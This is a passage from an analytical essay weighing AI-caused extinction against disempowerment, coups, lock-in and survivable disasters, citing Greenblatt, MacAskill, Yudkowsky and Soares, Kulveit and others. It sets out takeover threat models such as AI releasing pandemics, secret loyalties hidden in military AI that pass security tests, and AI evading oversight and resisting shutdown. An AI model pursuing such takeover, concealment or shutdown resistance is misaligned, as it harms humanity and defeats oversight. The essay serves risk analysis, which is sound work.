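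Erler sees even less reason to expect a rogue AI to have the qualities of a worthy heir. In the usual stories, such a system started as a tool and pursues its goal in a way its builders never intended, for instance by giving everyone cancer to speed up the search for a cure. If people could survive by becoming conscious successors, though, Erler would call the result a "benign" extinction, because only the species would disappear.

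In *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (2024), Lavazza and Vilaça accept that a perfect "zombie" AI, which carries out orders without consciousness, would not preserve the value that humans have. The robots they describe would be valuable for working toward new forms of conscious life, and might themselves be hybrids that include lab-grown human brain tissue. They thus concede most of what is in dispute. If unconscious successors matter mainly because they could bring back conscious beings, an AI that killed everyone would be a worthwhile successor only if it had that goal, and the fact that it took over is no evidence that it would.

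They also stress that they don't want to hasten extinction. After a critic linked their proposal to "digital eugenics", Vilaça (2026) repeated in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments* that the proposal was a last resort for a world where extinction had become irreversible.

In *Sentientism Still Under Threat*, Kammerer defends the view that phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience, is probably morally insignificant. If so, Erler's sleepwalker is a poor guide to whether an AI matters morally, and an AI with aims and relationships but no experiences might matter as much as a person.

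Yudkowsky and Soares object that even a conscious AI might leave a worthless future. They care about the welfare of AI minds and think humanity should build superintelligence someday. But a conscious AI need not want to create other happy minds, and unconscious machinery might serve its goals more efficiently. They also argue that most possible minds don't value a variety of civilizations, so the first superintelligence would probably use its head start to prevent any others. This is a good reason to think that the bottom left-hand case is unlikely, since it requires a system that has just killed everyone to be conscious and have good values.

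Someone who cares only about total welfare might have to say that AI killing everyone was for the best, if the AI civilization that followed had far more welfare than a human one would have had. But on Frick's view that humanity itself is valuable, replacing it with something equally good would still destroy something that people had reason to preserve. On Scheffler's view, the loss depends on which of the things people value would continue, and human friendships would not. Knutzen's view about unfinished projects is harder to apply, because AI systems might complete humanity's science sooner than humans would, and it isn't obvious that the discoverers have to be human.

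Under both the equivalence view and contractualism, the takeover is wrong whatever the successor is like, because the successor's happiness would not benefit the eight billion people it had killed.

### How many people a takeover would kill

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guesses in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that a takeover by misaligned AI systems would have about a 25 percent chance of causing extinction and would kill about half of all people in expectation. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, but he sets out the possible causes of death unusually clearly.

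| Cause | Example | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | AI-run factories grow until their heat boils the oceans | 15% | A 25% chance that a large share of people die, including the extinction cases |
| The takeover itself | An AI releases a pandemic so that people cannot fight back | 5%, if industrial expansion does not cause extinction | About 25% of people die on average |
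| A wish to kill or remake people | An AI rewires everyone's brain to approve of it | 4% | An 8% chance of many deaths |

Together, these estimates imply about a one in four chance that an AI takeover causes human extinction. In takeovers that don't, about 35 percent of people die on average, so the expected death toll of a takeover is roughly half of humanity.

These numbers depend on Greenblatt's definitions. He counts people as dead if an AI changes them beyond recognition without their informed consent, but not if they agree to continue as uploads, digital copies of their brains. He defines extinction as every human being dead within 300 years because of the takeover. One reader pointed out that many religious people would find uploading more frightening than death. The estimates would be higher for anyone who thinks that an uploaded person has died and the upload is only a good imitation.

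Greenblatt expects survivors mainly because sparing people would take few of an AI's resources. An AI with no reason to keep humans alive would kill them all, probably as a by-product of growth. But moving everyone into shelters would probably slow that growth by less than a month, and the delay would lose well under a billionth of the resources that AI systems could eventually reach. Leaving the Earth intact would give up more, though probably still less than a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads might use a trillionth.

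A very weak motive to spare people could therefore be enough, and Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI would have one at 85 percent. An AI might come to care somewhat about people during training, or someone else might offer it something in exchange for sparing them. The offer could come from an alien civilization that the AI meets later. The exchange could also be with an agent that the AI never meets, if each can predict what the other would do and acts as though they had made a deal.

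He gives a 20 percent chance that a weak motive to save humanity would not be enough. The AI might be so impatient that it would not accept even a month's delay. Several AI systems might be racing for resources, so that any that stopped would fall behind. Or saving humanity might be such a low priority that the AI never got round to it, just as people rarely get round to their trillionth priority. With an 85 percent chance that a weak motive exists and an 80 percent chance that it would then be enough, the chance of both is about 70 percent.

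Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, made a similar argument in 2023 in reply to Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*. He calculated that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and noted that people spend far more than that on preserving the environment or honoring gods they doubt exist. He still gave a 50 percent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 percent of people, and a two-thirds chance that it would then kill everyone, for about a one in three chance of extinction. He later lowered his estimates of both mass death and extinction. He worried most about a war between AI systems, because growing a few days faster could win the war for one of them, even though it would gain AI systems as a group almost nothing.

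### The case that everyone would die

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that sparing people would take very little of an AI's resources, but deny that this is a reason to expect it. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky calculates that the Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to give up that share of its energy to let sunlight reach us. The same share of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it.

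People couldn't expect to buy the sunlight either. Trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at producing everything, but that doesn't guarantee that the weaker side can earn enough to live on. Many horses were slaughtered when cars arrived. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, another part of the book's supplement, similarly argues that a superintelligence that wanted advice or diverse perspectives could design other minds to supply them more efficiently.

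Soares gives several reasons why an indifferent AI would kill everyone. It could burn the biosphere for energy or enclose the Sun, which would freeze the Earth. People who had built one superintelligence might build another, and killing them would be easier than watching them forever. He said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that people tend to die as a side effect if AI systems don't care about them and use the world's resources for their own ends.

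Since Greenblatt and Christiano agree about a completely indifferent AI, the dispute is mostly about whether an AI would care slightly about humans. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that it would have to care in exactly the right way. Suppose an AI devoted a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction, or hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might decide that all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematode worms. Its other preferences would also interfere with this one, as people who love nature might want to get rid of its more painful parasites.

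These examples weaken the hope of a good life under AI more than the hope of survival. People stuck with the morality of the 2020s would still be alive, so their case belongs in the top right-hand cell of the table. But some of the examples end in death, and an AI that edited people to its own taste would also count as killing them under Greenblatt's definition.

A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* raised a more basic objection, that an AI that valued humanity slightly might still choose the extra galaxy it could reach by not waiting over the Earth every time. Similarly, someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of their fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, a willingness to give up a small share of whatever one has. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people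 would not kill everyone on a planet to gain another galaxy. That is plausible about people, but it doesn't answer the objection that AI systems might not share this human habit.

The argument that an AI would spare people because doing so would take few resources is also weaker for deaths during the takeover, when killing people might decide who wins. Another commenter noted that an AI only a little smarter than humanity would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and rival AI systems. Once it had enough robots to do without human workers, it could remove all these dangers with an engineered virus. Greenblatt answered that human coups are surprisingly bloodless, and that an AI gradually gaining power would only provoke resistance by killing people early. But coup leaders usually want a population to govern and other countries to trade with, and an AI might need neither. Greenblatt acknowledges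 that a weak motive to spare people would not help much during a takeover.

Some critics give much higher figures than Greenblatt for the chance that an AI takeover would cause extinction. One reader of his notes put the chance that an AI would care about humans even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent. By Greenblatt's reasoning about indifferent AI systems, that implies extinction in roughly 85 percent or more of takeovers. In a later comment, Greenblatt moved somewhat toward these critics, putting the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people at about 35 percent and the chance that it would cause something like extinction at about 25 percent. If his other figures stayed the same, about a third of takeovers would end in extinction.

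Linch, a commenter on Hutchinson's post, finds a toll of around 35 percent implausible and expects a takeover to kill either fewer than 5 percent of people or more than 95 percent. This seems right for many scenarios, because people who saw the oceans warming would fight back, which would give the AI a new reason to kill them. An expected toll of 50 percent may therefore reflect roughly even odds that almost nobody or almost everybody dies.

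All these numbers are guesses about the motives of systems that don't exist yet. They give little support to the claim that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone, and even less to the idea that people would probably be fine.

### Whether anything could keep life from the stars

In his May 2026 reply to Hutchinson, MacAskill estimated a less than 1 percent chance that an event before 2100 will prevent Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars. He thought it more likely than not that some event by then will meaningfully affect the long-term value of Earth-originating civilization, though he would lower this estimate if the effect had to be predictable.

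The first figure is so low because MacAskill thinks civilization could continue in several ways after a catastrophe. If AI disempowers humanity, he puts the chance that humans survive beyond 2100 at perhaps 80 percent. Supporting all of present civilization would take only about one part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources, and some AI systems might keep people alive out of nostalgia, to honor a promise or to run experiments. If people died anyway, the AI would still spread through space. If an engineered disease killed everyone before such an AI existed, another species capable of technology would probably evolve while the Earth was still habitable.

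Tristan Katz, another commenter, asked what MacAskill meant by saying that the human species continues in "most worlds" where AI disempowers it. People can imagine many such worlds, but extinction might still be the most likely result, and Katz finds the arguments for that compelling. MacAskill's 80 percent figure addresses this objection because it is a probability rather than a count of scenarios. However, it rests on the same argument that keeping humans alive would take few of an AI's resources, which Yudkowsky and Soares reject.

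A commenter, Jari, asked whether the estimate allowed for mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognize. Someone could create it before advanced AI arrives. If it killed much of the natural world along with humanity, another intelligent species would be less likely to evolve. Jari added that technologies invented over the next 75 years could make destroying the world much easier. Both are fair objections to a figure as low as 1 percent, and MacAskill did not explain how he allowed for these dangers.

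The estimate also depends on what counts as life. If the chance of an AI takeover this century is one in ten, which is Ord's figure for an AI catastrophe, and a quarter of takeovers cause extinction, AI has a 2.5 percent chance of killing everyone. MacAskill can accept that and still keep his estimate below 1 percent, because he counts the AI that killed everyone as Earth-originating life that will spread into space. Someone who thinks an unconscious AI is not alive would count the same event as the end of life's prospects in space.

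### What would be lost in a takeover

MacAskill concludes that AI safety is about "who we want to guide the future" rather than whether there will be one. This goes too far if it suggests that eight billion possible deaths are a side issue, but it describes the long-term stakes well. People who disagree with him about the death toll largely agree with him about those stakes. Greenblatt thinks that whether the chance of extinction given a takeover is 10 or 90 percent probably shouldn't change what most people in the field do, since humanity would lose control of the future either way. Soares concedes that humanity might end up in an alien zoo or on a spare asteroid, but says this matters little to him compared with making the wider universe wonderful.

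Other commenters objected to that last remark. They argued that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so they will take a warning of certain death literally. One compared the warning to a climate activist's false claim that missing an emissions target would soon kill everyone. Soares replied that he did expect death, and that he saw no plausible way for humanity to continue without people dying first.

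The death toll matters most to people who hold the equivalence view. For them, a takeover that kills 90 percent of people is more than three times as bad as one that kills 25 percent, and they would have to object to a takeover that killed almost nobody on other grounds, such as the loss of freedom. For someone who cares mainly about the long-term future, takeovers with very different death tolls are almost equally bad if the AI wastes the universe after each of them.

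Premise 2 is therefore too narrow. Some of the worst AI outcomes would be extinctions, but by Greenblatt's first estimate three quarters of takeovers would leave people alive, and most of the future could be lost in those too. A reader asked MacAskill whether AI safety is then more about empowering the right people than about aligning any particular technology. It can't be only about that, because people who cannot control their AI systems will not guide the future. But if the long-term danger is a future shaped by the wrong values, those values could also be a person's.

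## Disempowerment and lock-in: permanent loss without extinction

Humanity could survive and still permanently lose almost all the value of its future. This possibility counts against premise 3 of the argument for putting extinction first, which is that AI harms short of extinction are recoverable or small by comparison. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi imagine a misaligned superintelligence that creates a nearly worthless future but conserves *Homo sapiens*, the way people have conserved giant pandas. The species would survive, but almost everything that made the second gap large would be lost.

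Most losses of power are reversible. People often hand decisions to doctors, pilots and governments while keeping ways to take them back. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore distinguish how little influence people currently have from whether they can realistically regain it. Disempowerment is permanent only when people have lost both their influence and any realistic means of regaining it. Countries under foreign occupation have very little influence, but many have become independent again after decades. Premise 3 would hold if people disempowered by AI could always regain their influence, or if they lost little of value in the meantime.

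### What people would lose

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss that powerful AI systems could cause. People suffer domination if AI systems have illegitimate power over them, incapacitation if they can no longer build good lives for themselves, and disenfranchisement if humanity has no influence over the direction of civilization.

One can happen without the others. A rich AI system might employ millions of people on good terms, which could leave them better able to live as they like. Bales also imagines that humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilization there. The AI systems might leave the Earth alone because they care slightly about people, or because people have weapons that make an attack too risky. Life on Earth could be very good, but humanity would have no say in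 almost everything that happened afterward.

Whether this would be nearly as bad as extinction depends on what the lost future would have contained. Sagan's 500 trillion future people all live on Earth and could still be born in this case, so by his count hardly anything would be lost. Someone who expected humanity to settle the galaxy would say that nearly everything would be lost, unless the AI civilization was itself worth having. Bales leaves open whether this counts as disempowerment.

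A human dictator is a harder case for these definitions. If one person decides everything, humanity is not disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because a human being is still deciding. But everyone else is dominated, and if the dictator's rule is permanent, they and their descendants have lost control over the future just as they would have if an AI system had taken it.

### How people could lose control gradually

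Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how humanity could lose its influence without any AI system plotting against it. They argue that institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions have never been able to run without people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than deliberate pressure such as voting and striking, and that people overlook it because it has never been absent.

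For over a century, about 60 percent of American GDP has gone to labor. Shops sell coffee because people have money to buy it, and most of them have money because they work. If AI systems can do nearly every job better and more cheaply, a company that insists on human approval for each decision will lose business to companies that don't. Workers will stop learning skills that they expect machines to take over, which will speed up the change. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages would not show that people were safe.

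Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them, which limited how harmful a lasting ideology could be. That limit would no longer apply if AI systems produced and passed on most culture. A small early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in training data. Models from other companies could later adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

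Finally, governments have provided schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. A government that got its revenue, administration and security from AI would have much less reason to do so. It might still hold elections, but the winners would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant.

| | What ties it to people now | If people lose relative influence | If people lose nearly all influence |
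|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | People do the work and buy the products | People get richer, but most activity serves AI systems | AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and some necessities become unaffordable |
| Culture | Ideas need human followers to survive | Human art thrives at the margins of a culture made mostly by AI | AI systems spread ideologies that harm people, and use people to fight over them |
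| State | Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials | Services improve while votes and protests matter less | The state protects itself and treats people as a nuisance |

This might be irreversible because people would have to regain their influence through the same institutions they were losing control of. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone a generous income, that would prevent poverty, but it would also make people dependent on the state just when the state no longer depended on them. If the payments stopped, people who lived entirely on them would have nothing to fall back on, unlike a worker who loses their savings but can still earn a living. Laws against manipulative AI content would similarly give the government more control over what people read. Revolution has always been the last resort, but AI surveillance and automated weapons might prevent it.

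David Krueger, who ranks extinction above every other concern, co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper presents extinction as one way disempowerment could end, but it would count a permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe even if people lived comfortably.

The best evidence that governments neglect people they don't need comes from states funded by oil. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI output, asserts that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments do not depend on them. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money pays for public services and many government jobs. These two countries better support the milder prediction that people whose labor does not fund the state can live well but have little say in how it is run. Norway, which was a stable democracy when it found oil and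 has remained one, suggests that even this lack of say is avoidable. But the Norwegian state still needs its citizens to staff its army and ministries, and a fully automated state would not.

The paper's own remedy shows how hard the problem is to escape. The paper proposes that governments pass the tax soon, before they lose their reasons to care about citizens. But the more money the tax raised, the less governments would need from their citizens.

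Evidence that the process has begun is weaker. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that teams of people and AI systems will compete with other people before AI systems do so on their own. If the people in those teams let AI judgments replace their own, and the teams outperform everyone else, important work could drift away from human values while people still hold the jobs. This is a plausible first stage, but it doesn't guarantee the later ones. The share of income going to labor should fall if Kulveit and colleagues are right, but it was still stable when they wrote.

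In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, accepts their point about culture. But he finds the overall argument convincing only if AI systems have goals of their own, or if a few people control them. Otherwise, people can have AI systems invest their money, explain legislation and warn them when they are losing influence. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that considers letting AI systems run corporations, likewise expects people to keep the power to vote and to regulate AI, even if these corporations own much of the economy.

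Defenders of the hypothesis reply that an AI system loyal to an institution may not be loyal to the people nominally in charge of that institution. The British tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king does not decide what it collects or how the money is spent. Future voters and shareholders might likewise have only nominal power over governments and companies.

English kings noticed that they were losing power, however. Charles I fought a civil war to keep it and was executed in 1649, and opponents drove James II from the throne in 1688. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out this kind of conflict. These accounts include feedback that speeds up the loss of control but none that slows it down. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening to them and organize against it, perhaps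 violently, and the expectation of very powerful AI might cause major upheaval before the AI arrives.

This is a strong objection to the idea that humanity would be disempowered without resisting, but it gives less reason to think resistance would succeed. A country that restricted AI might fall behind one that didn't, so resistance would have to succeed in most of the powerful countries. It would also have to come early, while a strike could still stop production and soldiers could still refuse to fire. Jedlička argues that the future could branch in many directions, which makes permanent disempowerment less likely but no easier to reverse.

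Davidson's objection helps a defender of premise 3 even less, because one of the conditions he names, a few people controlling the AI systems, could by itself cause a permanent loss.

### How a small group could seize power

Rulers have always needed other people to cooperate. Even a totalitarian government has to find people to guard its prisons and fire on crowds, and they sometimes refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to take power in August 1991, elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. With an army of machines that obeyed only them, the plotters would not have needed the troops' cooperation.

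*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A president or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. People at an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that the army later adopts, so that military robots pass every security test and then carry out a coup. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to design weapons, plan strategy and persuade the public until nobody could stop them.

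In all these cases, the AI systems do exactly what the plotters want. Research that makes AI more obedient could therefore reduce the risk of an AI takeover while making a takeover by humans easier. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend checking AI systems for secret loyalties and giving several independent groups access to the most advanced ones.

Most coups don't lead to permanent rule, because dictators die, their allies turn on them, and their successors want different things. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes how AI could remove these limits. If Stalin had been able to train an AI that closely imitated him, copies of it could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. The regime would have had no succession crisis and no disloyal officers. A later ruler might also be able to design the next generation, whether digital or biological, to approve of the regime,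 and would then not need to spy on people to prevent rebellion.

A new dictator would not need all of this technology at the start. A dictator who was secure for 10 years could use that time to become secure for another 20, and use those 20 years to secure 40 more. MacAskill calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". The decisive moment could therefore come well before anyone can make a regime last forever.

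There is plenty of evidence that people would try to lock in their power. Stalin's purges killed around a million people between 1936 and 1938. In the thirteenth century, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, that killed about 200,000 people. By 1350 the sect had vanished from Europe. MacAskill uses cases like these to show how often people in power suppress their rivals. Some effects of suppression also last, since nobody has revived the Cathar church. There is much less evidence that AI could do the work of a loyal army and police force for centuries, because no government has tried it.

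Other countries are the biggest obstacle to a permanent dictatorship. A coup gives someone control of one state, and foreign armies have ended regimes that looked secure at home, such as Nazi Germany. To rule permanently, a dictator would have to dominate the world or be safe from attack indefinitely. MacAskill thinks either could happen. If AI systems rapidly improve themselves, a country with a small lead could soon be far stronger than all the others. Or technology could make defense so much easier than attack that a regime could survive among its enemies. These scenarios are reasons to take the possibility seriously, but both depend on how quickly AI advances and how evenly it spreads.

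The dictator would also have to trust the AI systems. Replacing human officers would remove the people best placed to notice if the systems had goals of their own. Bella, commenting on Hutchinson's post, wrote that a totalitarian ruler might hand so much control to AI that an AI takeover became more likely. If so, some coups would not lead to a lasting human dictatorship but could still lead to permanent disempowerment or extinction.

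### Whether everything except extinction fades

Even if AI changed who held power, the change might not last. In May 2026, Hutchinson defended extinction's special status by arguing that the effects of nearly everything else fade over time. AI might make dictators immortal, but Hutchinson points out that dictators have also lost power because new technology shifted the balance against them. He expects AI to bring new technology unusually fast, so a dictator who gained power through one breakthrough could lose it through a later one.

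In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi use "persistence skepticism" for the view that only the existence of a civilization has predictable effects on the very long-term future. They point out that this view is an odd foundation for work on AI risk. An AI that killed everyone would probably build its own civilization, so a persistence skeptic has no long-term reason to prevent an AI takeover. The skeptic can object that the AI's civilization would be worse than a human one, but that means predicting how an event this century will affect the quality of civilization for millions of years. It is hard to justify making that prediction about AI but not about a permanent dictatorship.

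A defender could answer that an AI's values might differ from ours far more than any dictator's. That would justify more worry about AI takeover, but it would not support the claim that the effects of everything except extinction fade. People who share Frick's view that humanity itself is valuable have a reason to prevent extinction regardless of how long other changes last.

MacAskill's essay for Forethought explains why the past may be a poor guide to how long changes will last. A roulette ball bounces unpredictably for a while, but it always ends up in one slot. Societies have kept changing because people could not control what happened after they died, and because inventions, disasters and foreign rivals kept upsetting their plans. Advanced AI could weaken all of these causes. Drawing on earlier work by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, MacAskill describes how a government that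 dominated the world could make a constitution permanent:

1. It trains an AI system to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal.
2. It gives this system control of the police and the army, which would also consist of AI systems and robots.
3. It stores copies of the system in many places, so that no accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. It regularly reloads the original and has it check that newer versions still have the same goal.

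Human institutions have lacked the last step. American judges disagree about what the Constitution's framers meant, but they cannot ask James Madison. Two countries could use the same method to enforce a treaty, so it does not require a world government.

There may eventually be little new technology left to invent. If AI speeds up research enough, humanity could make most of the remaining discoveries within decades. A dictator would face many dangers during those decades but few afterward. Hutchinson's point is therefore a good reason to doubt that the first regime to gain control would keep it, but not to doubt that some later one would.

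Space settlement could lock in values and forms of government even without a dictator. Star systems may be easy to defend because they are far apart and their owners could put up clouds of dust against attackers or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted. If so, the first groups to settle them might keep control, and preserve their own values and forms of government, for as long as the stars lasted. Hutchinson doubted this when a reader suggested it, arguing that later, faster spacecraft would overtake the first ones. But MacAskill argues that, soon after AI transforms industry, a few minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output could send small craft to every star in the galaxy at close to the speed of light. Craft sent much later could not overtake them.

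MacAskill and Assadi think that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. This is a judgment about technologies that don't exist yet, and they do not derive it from a model. The opposing view, that a world transformed by AI will be as changeable as the past, is also a judgment. Hutchinson acknowledges that trusting this intuition may be a mistake, because the transformed world should be unrecognizable. Hutchinson ends the post still unsure, but inclined to give somewhat more priority than before to risks that would leave people alive.

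Another reply to the argument is that preventing extinction may not have permanent effects either. Ben Millwood, replying to Hutchinson, pointed out that humanity could survive this century and die out in a later one. Saving it now has a huge effect on the long-term future only if the time of perils hypothesis is true. At a constant risk of 20 percent per century, humanity would have about a 1 percent chance of surviving another 2,000 years after a successful rescue, so the benefit of preventing extinction would also fade over time.

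Anyone who thinks that survival can be made permanent needs to explain how. Millwood observes that most people mention space settlement, but if distance protects people, it may also protect their ideas and social structures. The other common answer, a benign superintelligence that prevents all future catastrophes, would itself lock in values.

The parallel is not exact, because a constitution survives only if someone keeps enforcing it, whereas humanity survives if any of its descendants do, however much they have changed. A scattered civilization might therefore last for billions of years while its values changed constantly. Millwood accepts that someone could reasonably believe this. But it is a specific forecast that humanity's survival will become secure while dictators and their ideas remain vulnerable, and Hutchinson's observations about the past do not establish it.

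MacAskill also questions whether extinction is permanent in the relevant sense. He puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe at around 50 percent, even if no other species on Earth replaced humans. He also thinks another species probably would evolve to replace us. Together, these views imply about a three in four chance that some other civilization would settle it. If the replacements were as good as humanity in expectation, preventing extinction would do only about a quarter as much good for the long-term future as it first seems. The estimates are very speculative, and the discount doesn't apply for people who care about humanity in particular. But a persistence skeptic who cares about civilization in general has no obvious reason to assume that a human one would be better.

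### Outcomes worse than extinction

Some futures would be worse than extinction, though extinction is at the bottom of Parfit's list. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes one called "Common-sense Infernotopia", in which someone has used all the resources of the solar system to keep enormous numbers of beings alive in excruciating pain. Almost anyone would prefer a painless end to humanity. One of Hutchinson's readers suggested that less extreme futures could also be worse than extinction, because the suffering involved in extinction would soon be over, while people might have to endure a tyranny or a cruel superintelligence for a very long time.

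Someone could create such a future deliberately. In the essay for Forethought, MacAskill suggests that the people most likely to become dictators are more likely than others to be sadists or psychopaths, and to do things like torture their enemies for entertainment. With advanced AI, they could keep both themselves and their victims alive. Mass suffering could also be a by-product, as it is in factory farming. If digital minds can suffer and have no legal protection, their owners might create trillions of them to do unpleasant work.

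Very bad futures like these are probably much less likely than good ones. Few people want to maximize suffering, and an AI with no interest in people would have little reason to keep them alive and in pain. But even a small chance of such a future could affect how we rank risks. Suppose extinction is worth 0, a flourishing future is worth 100 and a future of mass suffering is worth −100. If humanity survives, it has a 99 percent chance of flourishing and a 1 percent chance of mass suffering, so survival is worth 98 in expectation. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point then gains 0.98. If humanity survives, replacing the 1 percent chance of mass suffering with flourishing gains 2, about twice as much.

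The figure of −100 assumes that the worst future is as bad as the best is good. If it were a hundred times as bad, survival would be worth −1, and reducing the risk of extinction would do slight harm in expectation. MacAskill and Assadi show how a common view of value can lead to a more extreme result. Many people feel that a happy civilization of 100 billion people is close to the best possible future, and that making it ten times as large would not make it nearly ten times as good. But a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. There are roughly 10<sup>22</sup> star systems within reach, so on this view the badness of suffering could grow by that factor while the value of happiness hardly grew. Anyone who accepted both judgments would have to regard humanity's survival as bad on balance if the chance of the worst future were above one in 10<sup>22</sup>.

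MacAskill and Assadi present this conclusion as a problem for the view that there is a limit to how good the future can be but none to how bad, and do not endorse it themselves. People can avoid it by rejecting that view or by refusing to let such tiny probabilities decide what they do. It would be harder to defend ranking extinction as the worst outcome, since that requires either denying that any future could be worse than none or treating the chance of such a future as zero.

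None of this makes extinction a sensible goal, even for someone who mainly fears mass suffering. In the first example, turning a 1 percent chance of mass suffering into a 1 percent chance of extinction gains 1, half as much as turning it into a chance of flourishing. Deliberately causing extinction would also give up the 99 percent chance. A more reasonable response would be to keep sadists away from absolute power and legally protect any digital minds that can suffer. An agenda ranked only by the chance of extinction would put neither near the top.

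## AI disasters that humanity could survive

Premise 3 also covers disasters from which humanity could recover. Herman Kahn, an American strategist at the RAND Corporation, made his name by studying such outcomes for nuclear war. One table in his book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), headed "Tragic But Distinguishable Postwar States", starts at two million dead and matches each death toll to the years the economy would need to recover. Every outcome in the table falls between peace and extinction, where Parfit's list has only one entry. *Courtship Doctrine* (Nicoll 2014), a review of the book, contrasts two wars of the kind Kahn wanted planners to tell apart, one in which the United States loses a third of its people and two generations of economic growth, and another in which it loses nine tenths of its people and a century of growth.

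Kahn thought the differences between the possible outcomes of a nuclear war were worth planning for because preparation could change which one happened. *How Many Can Be Saved* (Kahn, 1959) reported a RAND study which found that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe, in some ways an unprecedented one, but that it would have limits, and that those limits might depend heavily on measures taken before the war. Many people at the time assumed instead that an all-out nuclear war would annihilate both sides whatever anyone did, which would make shelters pointless. If the toll could be 5 million or 50 million, there is a very good reason to build them.

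*Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), a collection of Kahn's remarks on strategy, includes his opinion that the public of the early 1950s could hardly distinguish a war that killed 2 million people from one that killed 100 million. Kahn knew his figures were uncertain. He defended them by saying that arguments without numbers were no less misleading, and that numbers at least made his meaning clear.

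Many readers were appalled. The Washington Examiner's *Nuclear Philosopher* (2005) quotes the mathematician James R. Newman, who called Kahn's book "a moral tract on mass murder". The more serious charge was that Kahn made nuclear war more thinkable, because leaders who believed their country could survive a war might take greater risks of starting one.

Kahn gave his critics some grounds for this. In a 1960 article, he called the ability to survive a war prudent insurance against an accidental war, but he also wanted the United States to be able to threaten war credibly. Shelters would have served both purposes. But he favored a pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, and he opposed small battlefield weapons because they would blur the line between nuclear and conventional war. His book may also have frightened some people out of complacency. Reason's *On Herman Kahn* (2005) quotes the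 writer Norman Podhoretz, who thought the book would do more than the pacifists' books to convince a skeptic that the balance of terror offered no security.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

AI disasters also vary in severity, and preparation could change how bad they are. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes RAND exercises on government preparedness for advanced AI, including one on a "viral uplift" scenario. The proposals include better biological surveillance, early warning systems and counterintelligence. Early warning of an engineered disease would be useful whether the disease could kill one person in a hundred or nearly everyone.

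The charge that planning encourages recklessness is weaker for AI than for nuclear war. Kahn's government wanted to be able to threaten a nuclear war, but hardly any government would gain from threatening to lose control of its own AI systems. Still, a government that was confident it could survive an AI disaster might be more willing to race its rivals to build dangerous systems.

The comparison fails if the cause of the disaster outlasts it. Kahn's favorite example of recovery was the Soviet Union, which lost a third of its wealth and had 40 percent of its people and industry in territory occupied by German armies, yet by his account rebuilt in six years. The Soviets had driven the Germans out before they rebuilt. Nuclear weapons, too, are gone once they explode, and Kahn's hopes for survivors assumed that nobody had built a doomsday machine. A hostile AI could still be running after the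 disaster it caused. If it controlled power stations and factories, it could stop people from rebuilding, even if most of them had survived.

Kahn could also assume that the enemy had a great deal to lose. He thought an attacker would first try to limit the damage to himself, so the two sides had something to bargain over. An AI system with copies in many countries might have less to lose in a war than any government would.

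This difference matters less for disasters that today's AI could cause. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgment that current systems cannot make humanity lose control. They would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. Until then, disasters are more likely to come from people misusing AI or deploying it carelessly, with no hostile system left in charge afterward. Axios also notes recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own, so this may soon change.

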